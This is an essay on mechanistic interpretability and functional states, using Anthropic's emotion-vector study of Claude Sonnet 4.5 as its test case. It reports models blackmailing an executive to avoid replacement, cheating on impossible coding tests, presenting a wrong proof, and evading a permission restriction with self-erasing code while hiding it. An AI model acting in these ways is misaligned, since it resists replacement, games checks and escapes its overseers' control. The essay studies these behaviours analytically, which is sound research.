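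Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. Each of these can continue any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### How different are the rivals?

The counts overstate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. Many of the rival interpretations are closely related.

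Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another network trained on XOR. In 12 of them, a certain unit computes NAND and its neighbour computes NOR ("neither"). In the other 12, the functions are swapped. Both readings are possible because each unit, like Shagrir's device, has three levels of activation. Activation is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are. A boundary just above the lowest range makes the unit a NAND gate, and a boundary just below the highest range makes it a NOR gate.

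A better description is that each unit indicates *how many* inputs are on. It fits all three levels, and we can derive both of the other descriptions from it. Méloux and colleagues excluded such descriptions by allowing only variables with two values. That was a reasonable way to make the search finite, but it means some of the indeterminacy comes from describing the units too coarsely.

Four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR also matched this network. One combines OR with NAND, and another combines NOR with AND. These two use the same units with the values 0 and 1 swapped, so they differ only as the two labellings of the electronic gate do. Each formula can also be located in two ways, because either of two units can serve as OR in the first formula or NOR in the second.

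Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But two units in different places can both carry the value of OR. This fits Horgan's suggestion that a mental state could have several realisers in one person at one moment. It is ordinary multiple realisation, and it casts no doubt on which function the network computes.

We should worry about the rival explanations that have different intermediate steps. For example, "The model became desperate and so resorted to blackmail" includes desperation as an intermediate step. If another explanation passes the same tests without including anything like desperation, the tests have not shown that the model was desperate.

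### Rival groups of neurons in language models

Researchers can't search a whole language model exhaustively in this way, but they can search a small part of one. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, using three smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer. In one example, the first step is from *The Lion King* to Simba and the second is from Simba to Scar.

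For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. The proportion ranged from 3 in 10 to 7 in 8 across models. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz treats this finding as exploratory, having chosen the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

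So an effect can often be traced to more than one set of neurons, even within the same 12. The result does not show that the two subsets perform different functions, or that they perform the same one, since they might change the answer by different routes. Activations copied from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, which suggests that part of the effect was just disruption.

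Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can seem to have a more specific role than it has. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied from question to question, so the model depended on them even though they carried no detectable information about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm.

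Two other papers differ on whether rival circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally distinct circuits implement identical functions in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and compares this to degeneracy in biology. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, measurements showed that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If rival circuits are interchangeable, they are several realisers of one function; otherwise, at least one of them gives an incomplete or mistaken picture of what the model computes.

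### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

If a network has many acceptable interpretations, it is hard to tell whether two networks work the same way by interpreting each and comparing the results. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore compare networks without stating an interpretation of either. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They formalise this by measuring the distance between the two sets of implementations, so equivalence can be a matter of degree.

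Nobody can list every implementation, so the algorithm samples them. For each of two models, it produces variants by altering components that make no difference to the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.

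If the two models share an interpretation, neither answer should be more likely. The final score, which Sun and Toneva call *congruity*, is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the proportion of comparisons in which the model is closer to its own variant. It is 1 when p is a half, 0.5 when p is three quarters, and 0 when p is 1.

They first tried this on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

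The second test used real language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes do this in the same way, but that GPT-2 models do it differently. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results mostly agree with the earlier studies, but two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

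The method comes close to a test for "same function, different realiser". It checks whether two networks differ more than variants of one network do, much as Polger and Shapiro require us to separate differences in kind from individual differences. If we extend the method to alter directions as well as components, it also applies to the toy network. Changing h1 − h2 doesn't affect the behaviour when nothing depends on it, so networks that differ only in h1 − h2 would be variants of one another. Under Sun and Toneva's definition, the unused difference is therefore an implementation detail, as it would be for Funkhouser.

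However, the method compares how two networks perform a task, and networks that perform it differently can still share a functional state. A sorting network and a counting network have almost no congruity, yet both have a state that occurs when the list is complete and leads to the answer "yes". They share a functional state if its role includes only that cause and effect, but not if it also includes the steps in between. We therefore have to define the role before we can use congruity to look for its realisers.

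Researchers also need to know which behaviour they are studying before they can decide which components make no difference to it, so they cannot use the method to discover what counts as desperation. The method could miss a state that two networks share if no linear transformation relates their encodings of it. As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, researchers can also find that two models share an interpretation without learning what it is.

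Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence means little unless we fix a level of description. If we run any two networks with the same outputs side by side and average their results, both original algorithms are correct abstractions of the combined network, however different they are. So if two algorithms counted as equivalent whenever *some* level of description made them match, all networks with the same outputs would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva also cite a result by Denis Sutter and colleagues suggesting that, if we allow every possible mapping, almost any network with the right behaviour implements any algorithm for it. Restricting the mappings is therefore as important as deciding which variables to admit as dimensions of a state.

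### Adding criteria or accepting equivalence

Researchers could respond by adding criteria until only one description survives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to think that a single right answer exists. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. They judge explanatory faithfulness against the "ur-explanation", an ideal explanation in terms of the model's learned structure, and argue that this explanation is unique.

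Explanatory faithfulness rules out some rival descriptions. If a unit has three levels of activation, an explanation that gives it three levels matches it more closely than one that gives it two, so "this unit counts its inputs" is more faithful than either NAND or NOR. But the criterion doesn't separate descriptions that predict the same activations and interpret them differently. AND and OR match the electronic gate's voltages equally well. Similarly, the same activations can be described as adding numbers or as multiplying numbers encoded by their logarithms. A complete list of a network's activations and weights is unique, but it is not a functional description.

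*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends criteria that depend more on experiments. It separates the claim that a component matters to a behaviour from the claim that it plays a particular role, and advises researchers to look for interventions on which competing accounts of the role disagree. In one of its examples, from neuroscience, an area on each side of a mouse's brain shows preparatory activity before a planned movement. Each side might maintain its activity alone, the two might act as backups for each other, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover. This supported the view that the sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other. Recordings of undisturbed activity would have been consistent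 with all three accounts.

The alternative is to accept that activations fix a function only up to equivalence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if our aim is to predict or control a model, and they doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would always leave just one. They also point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They leave open whether interpretability researchers should still want a unique explanation, for example because it gives a better sense of understanding.

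Hu and colleagues' work supports this response too, since they urge researchers to look for what stays the same across implementations. They cite evidence that an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. There could still be a unique ur-explanation that people summarise in different ways, but words like "desperation" would then appear only in the summaries.

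For functional states, researchers should first add criteria until the surviving descriptions agree about every cause and effect that belongs to the state's role. They can then treat the descriptions as equivalent, because a functional state consists in those causes and effects, and any further disagreement is about something else. This standard is stricter than sameness of output, which would erase the difference between sorting and counting, and looser than sameness of every activation, which would rule out multiple realisation.

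Suppose that repeated failure makes a model more likely both to blackmail someone and to cheat on a test. Failure might cause desperation, which causes both, or it might lead to each by a separate route, with no common state. These explanations predict the same behaviour but different effects of interventions. If there is a common state, suppressing its realiser should reduce blackmail and cheating together, however researchers first found it. If there are two routes, researchers should be able to block either one and leave the other intact. A network could have both a common state and some separate routes, so the results may be mixed. They would still give a reason to prefer one description over the other, which a successful probe for "desperation" could not.

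## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a test case

If desperation is a single state that leads to both blackmail and cheating, changing it should change both. Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to testing this. When researchers steered the model with a vector for "desperate", it resorted to blackmail more often in one set of scenarios and cheated more often on programming tasks in another. The details of the experiments and the view of realisation we accept determine whether the vector is the model's desperation, a form of it or only part of what realises it.

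### Making and checking the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. In the prompt, which *World Properties without World Models* quotes, they told the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

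The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 in all. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes how to turn such stories into vectors:

1. For each story, average the activations at one layer over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
2. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for one emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
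3. Run the model on dialogues with no emotional content, find the main directions in which its activations vary there, and remove those directions from the vector. The researchers remove enough of them to account for half the variation.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its average activation is (4, 3) for stories about desperation and (2, 1) for all the stories. The difference is (2, 2). If activations on neutral text vary mainly in the first unit, the last step changes the first number to 0, which leaves (0, 2). The vector therefore depends partly on which texts the researchers treat as neutral.

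Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over a large collection of other documents and found that each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averaged word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* also separated stories about twelve emotions. In 84% to 88% of comparisons, a story about a given emotion scored higher for that emotion than a story about another one did.

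The result of another check is harder to explain by vocabulary. Researchers vary only the number in a message where a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The model must be combining the number with its context, since the same number would be harmless in a sentence about grains of rice.

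The vectors also predicted the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option made it prefer that option more.

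### What steering did to behaviour

In the blackmail scenarios, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

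The "desperate" vector became active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again when the model, as Alex, noted that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, as mentioned earlier, and that steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Moderate steering towards "anger" also made blackmail more common, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail too, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

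The programming tasks had requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would work on the test cases but not in general. It became less active once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

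Weakening "calm" increased cheating about as much as strengthening "desperate" did, but the two changes affected the model's writing differently. With less "calm", its output included text in capitals, a question about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. With more "desperate", its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. So the model can cheat for the same apparent reason whether or not its writing sounds desperate.

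### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has functional emotions. They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are produced by abstract representations of emotion concepts and resemble those of humans influenced by an emotion.

The claim that the model has a functional emotion is narrower than the claim that it has a functional state, because it requires a particular kind of mechanism. Another model could respond to failure and time pressure in exactly the same way without any abstract representation of desperation, in which case it would have the functional state but not the functional emotion.

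The researchers caution that their results do not show that the model feels anything, and that the vectors are mostly "local", which means they follow whichever emotion matters to the text the model is processing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's at the end. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the researchers also acknowledge that details of the stories may partly confound the vectors.

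### Repeating the study on other models

Hollowell applied the procedure to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The direction in which its 171 vectors varied most ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. The vectors' positions along this direction correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, or valence, at r = 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

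The next direction corresponded to arousal, which is high for excitement and low for contentment. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66. But this match appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as a replication.

Some of this structure exists before the network does any processing. In the fixed vectors that Gemma uses for individual tokens, the correlation with valence is 0.48, although the correlation with arousal is only 0.18. An arrangement of emotions from unpleasant to pleasant is therefore poor evidence that a model has anything like emotional states, because it could come from the way people use emotion words.

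Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, also found valence in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Arousal's correlation with human ratings depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's. A supposed dimension of emotion that weakens this much when the stories change may be a feature of the stories.

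Neither of these replications included steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* did, and steering changed behaviour at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The blackmail result may be less general. In Dejan's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, and emotion vectors had only modest effects. This is weak evidence that desperation matters less in Gemma, because steering could raise the rate by at most 14 percentage points.

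### Emotions or situations?

Peiris argues that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. On this hypothesis, the model represents things like how tight its constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action. A story about a desperate character usually describes someone running out of options, so a vector made from such stories will partly pick out that situation. Steering with the vector would then work because it also changes the model's representation of the situation.

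The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. Peiris reports that on tasks that models preferred, activity along the emotion vectors correlated with arousal at +0.35 to +0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to +0.22. The system card concludes that the vectors track engagement more than pleasure. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Sonnet 4.5, where vectors for pleasant emotions predicted what the model preferred.

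The effects of steering were also mixed. In one set of experiments, steering Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions made it more likely to take destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions made it less likely to do so. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both made the model treat its situation as calling for care.

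In another episode, the model attempted a proof that could not succeed. The "desperate" vector became more active while the model was trying honestly, less active when it settled for a trivial trick, and briefly more active when it doubted the trick. Then the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks that if the vectors track emotions, satisfaction with a wrong answer is anomalous. I don't think it is, because emotions usually depend on how things seem to whoever has them, and people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

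Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, strengthening the desperation should have made the model sound desperate. But a tendency to take drastic action need not come with a tendency to sound frantic, since someone can calmly rob a bank out of desperation. Peiris later cites the same experiment as a case where steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues report.

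The two hypotheses are closer than they look when applied to a functional state. Peiris attributes the cheating to a situation in which an agent under pressure has fewer and fewer options and so takes extreme measures. This also describes the causes and effects of desperation well. If a single internal state has those causes and effects, it plays the role of desperation, whatever researchers call it.

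Researchers may still not have found the right variable. Suppose that the "desperate" direction in the two-unit layer is (0.6, 0.8), but the later layers respond only to the first unit, which represents how few options remain. Adding twice the "desperate" direction raises the first unit by 1.2, which makes the model act more drastically, and the second unit by 1.6, which does nothing. The researchers would have found a direction that works for steering, but more than half of each change along it would have no effect.

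Researchers could check this by steering with only (0, 0.8), the part of the vector that leaves the first unit unchanged. If that has no effect on behaviour, the number of options produced the original effect. In a real model, they would first need a good candidate for the direction that represents the situation.

Peiris proposes a test that measures the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one of them, it got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features without starting from a list of emotion words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the system card does not report what the emotion vectors did. If the emotion vectors do not change while the concealment features are active, whatever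 drives the concealment lies outside the directions that the emotion vectors cover.

Peiris also suggests measuring the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. The system card does this for a feature related to unsafe code, and the ten emotion vectors nearest to that feature have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it. At that angle, less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of those vectors, though several together could account for more.

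These tests would show whether a monitor based on emotion vectors might miss concealment. They would be less informative about the blackmail, because a model could conceal things for strategic reasons and still resort to blackmail out of desperation. The more relevant proposal is to look for features related to cheating in the episodes of repeated failure. If they become active before the "desperate" vector does, desperation may be a sign that the model is about to cheat rather than the cause of the cheating. That account would still have to explain why adding the vector increases cheating, so researchers would need an intervention as well as evidence about timing.

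### Do the vectors do what emotions do?

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* raises a different objection, that the vectors may not play enough of an emotion's role. According to this commentary, the core functions of emotions are to interpret situations in light of the context and to reorganise processing in response. For example, a frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and they prepare to act.

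The evidence for interpretation is fairly good. The Tylenol example shows that the "afraid" vector responds to what a number means in its context. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, also relate emotion representations in several model families to appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how someone evaluates a situation.

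The commentators are less impressed by the vectors, because human emotions do not seem to have consistent signatures in the brain. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no emotion that was reliably associated with activity in a brain region of its own. A consistent vector for fear therefore looks to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

This argument is weak for a functional state. Multiple realisation allows a state to have different realisers, but it does not require them to vary within every system. The procedure also averages over 1,200 stories, so it would produce a single vector even if the underlying patterns varied.

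But other evidence suggests that a vector can be active when the model is only thinking about an emotion. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared the activity of the emotion vectors with another model's judgement of how much emotion the answers expressed. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. When the vectors indicated negative emotion that the judge did not see, the model was usually describing an emotion without expressing it. Thinking about distress could have the same effect on the vectors as being distressed.

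There is less evidence of reorganised processing. A language model's structure is fixed on each pass, but its layers calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, and those weights depend on the activations. Steering could therefore change what the model attends to, though Sofroniew and colleagues did not report measuring this. The commentary is too quick to infer from the fixed structure that nothing in the network narrows attention or speeds up decisions.

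Peiris later reported that steering Mythos Preview with emotion vectors changed how much it deliberated before acting, and that the system card describes negative emotions as making the model stop and think. This looks like a counterpart of slower decisions in humans. The change in Sonnet 4.5's preferences is also some evidence of a change in motivation, although preferring one described activity to another is very different from having an urge to act.

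The most serious gap is persistence, since fear normally lasts through an episode, whereas the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes that an emotion is a region of activation space or a path through it, rather than a single vector, and that it alters later processing and action. On this proposal, a high reading at one token is at most a moment of an emotion. The model's desperation in the blackmail scenario would include the rise as the deadline approached, the decision and the return to normal afterwards.

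How much this matters depends on how much we include in desperation's functional role. If the role is only to make drastic action more likely when attempts fail or time runs out, steering provides good evidence that something in Sonnet 4.5 plays much of that role. If it also includes narrowed attention and a lasting change in motivation, researchers have not yet shown that the model has the state.

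### What steering leaves open

In steering experiments, adding the "desperate" vector changed how often one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in certain scenarios, a causal effect that a probe alone could not show.

The result does not show that the vector is desperation. The position of a car's accelerator pedal affects the car's speed, but it is not the speed. Likewise, the vector could be an early step in a process that constitutes desperation, or one part of a larger pattern that does.

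It also does not show that the vector is the only realiser. Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons could each change a model's answer, and the same may be true here. To look for another realiser, researchers could hold the reading on the "desperate" vector at a normal level while the model's attempts keep failing. If the model takes drastic action as often as before, something else must be playing the role.

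Adding a large vector can make a model act drastically even if its drastic actions normally have some other cause. Another cause is less likely here because the vector also rises without steering before the model blackmails or cheats, and because blackmail falls to zero when researchers steer towards "calm". But calmness might prevent blackmail whatever its cause, as a sedative would prevent both a desperate robbery and a greedy one.

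Zare finds a similar gap using four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. The emotion vectors best meet the standard of use, because changing them changes behaviour. Nobody has yet established whether one method of reading emotions works across different subjects, or systematically tested whether the readings survive rephrasing. The standard of accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, since an emotion can be inappropriate but not false. Zare adds that the evidence of use is itself limited, because it does not show the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotions.

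### What each view says about the vector

We can treat the model's desperation as a state that failure and lack of time cause, and that makes drastic action more likely. This gives the four views something to disagree about. A high reading on the "desperate" vector does not guarantee that the assistant is in this state, because the reading was also high when the model was reading the pleas of the executive, who was the desperate one.

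The surrounding text therefore helps settle whose desperation it is. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, make a similar point with an example from Donald Davidson. A dermatologist might be unable to distinguish sunburn from an identical chemical burn by examining the skin, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. In the same way, nobody could tell from the reading alone whether Alex or the executive was desperate.

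On Yablo's view, a determinate must necessitate its determinable, so the reading alone cannot be a determinate of the assistant's desperation. A larger state consisting of the model's activations, its weights and enough of the text to show that the assistant is the one under pressure could be one. That state would be a specific way of being desperate, much as guzzling is a specific way of drinking. Yablo could add that desperation is a more proportional cause of the blackmail than this larger state, if the model would still have resorted to blackmail with slightly different activations.

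Funkhouser would call the larger state only a realiser. Desperation varies in intensity, and the reading may measure that intensity in Sonnet 4.5, as a firing rate might measure the intensity of pain in humans. Another model could be equally desperate with a different vector. Funkhouser could still recognise composed and frantic desperation as two forms of the same state if the way a model expresses desperation is part of desperation's role. They would count as two forms because they are expressed differently, and the difference in activations would only explain the difference in expression.

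Wilson's view still allows the answer to differ between researchers who study behaviour and those who study activations, but no finding yet shows that it does. The established generalisations about where emotion vectors occur and how they are arranged concern the realisers. To support Wilson's view, researchers would need generalisations that treat different activation patterns as different kinds of desperation.

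Lewis and Kim would identify desperation in Sonnet 4.5 with whatever internal state plays its role there. Anthropic comes close to this in its summary, where it writes that calling the model desperate points to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". Adolphs and Andler similarly think that we pick out an emotion by its function, although it is identical to a particular brain state. But desperation in Sonnet 4.5 cannot be identical to the reading alone, for the same reason that the reading is not a determinate.

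Kim might split the label "desperate" in several places. Zare reports that Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. The difference between composed and frantic cheating suggests another split, between being desperate and not being calm. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a LessWrong post, argues more radically that some functional emotions serve purposes specific to AI, such as reward hacking, and have no clear human counterpart. "Desperate" would then be a convenient name for a state that overlaps only partly with human desperation.

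I think Funkhouser's view fits the present evidence best. It lets researchers say that the vector helps to realise desperation, and perhaps measures its intensity, without positing a new form of desperation for every new pattern of activation. Experiments could still strengthen the case for splitting the label. For example, if extra time reduced cheating when "desperate" activation was high but not when "calm" activation was low, findings about one state would not apply to the other, and the two should have different names.

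### Strength, remainder and layer

Under these views, researchers still have to decide which variables to count as dimensions of desperation. Three candidates are the activation's strength along the desperation vector, the part of the activation at right angles to that vector, and the layer at which researchers measure it.

The vector's strength has the best claim to be a dimension of desperation. It rises with repeated failure, and increasing it makes blackmail and cheating more common, so it figures in the generalisations about desperation. It therefore meets the strict rule about laws, at least over the range in which more of the vector leads to more drastic action. The range matters because effects can reverse, as the effect of "anger" on blackmail did at high strengths. Strictly, the dimension is intensity, and strength along this vector is how it is measured in Sonnet 4.5, because a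 dimension of desperation in general cannot be a quantity that exists only in one model.

The part at right angles consists of thousands of variables, 4,607 in each layer of Gemma 2 27B. Many of them probably concern the topic or language of the text, and the strict rule excludes those if they make no difference to the causes or effects of desperation.

Nervousness is a less obvious case. Weakening the "nervous" vector increases blackmail, so nervousness may help to explain why only some desperate models resort to blackmail. But to count as a dimension of desperation, it would have to make a difference to desperation itself and not just to blackmail. A model can presumably be nervous without being desperate, which suggests that nervousness is a separate state that affects the same behaviour.

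Calmness could supply such a dimension. Suppose that in the two-unit layer "calm" points along (−0.8, −0.6) and "desperate" along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "calm" moves the activation by (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.96 along "desperate" and 0.28 at right angles to it. The larger part would make the model more desperate, and the smaller part might make it frantic. Researchers could test this by steering with only the smaller part, (0.224, −0.168), which leaves the strength of "desperate" unchanged. If the model became more frantic but no more likely to cheat, the smaller part would distinguish ways of being desperate, provided that how the model expresses desperation is part of the state's functional role.

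The case for including the layer is the weakest, although the choice of layer matters a great deal when taking a reading. Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence peaked by layer 16 of 42 in Gemma-4-E4B and then faded, whereas in Apertus-8B it was almost absent from the first half of the network and strong by layer 21 of 32. The direction that encoded valence also changed from layer to layer. By contrast, Hollowell found that the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B were arranged almost identically from layer 27 to layer 34, so the exact choice within that range makes little difference.

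Wilson's more generous rule might admit the layer as a dimension, because interpretability researchers can state generalisations that mention layers. But determinates at the same level normally exclude one another, as two shades of red do. Being desperate at layer 20 does not exclude being desperate at layer 31, because the model has activations at every layer whenever it processes a token, and the reading may be high at several of them. The layer is where researchers take the reading, as the wrist is where a doctor might take a pulse.

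A difference between layers could still be a clue to a real dimension. Suppose desperation affected the model's actions only when it was still detectable in the late layers, and otherwise affected only its choice of words. That would be a good reason to distinguish two kinds of desperation by their effects. The layers would only help researchers tell which kind was present.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not draw on S6, the full paper. The researcher's note says the tool refused that paper, ruled out other addresses for it, and asked you to decide whether it may be used; no decision was recorded. The study is told here from Anthropic's summary (S9) and from other pages that describe it, so the effect sizes for preferences and reward hacking are missing. They can be added if you clear S6. -->
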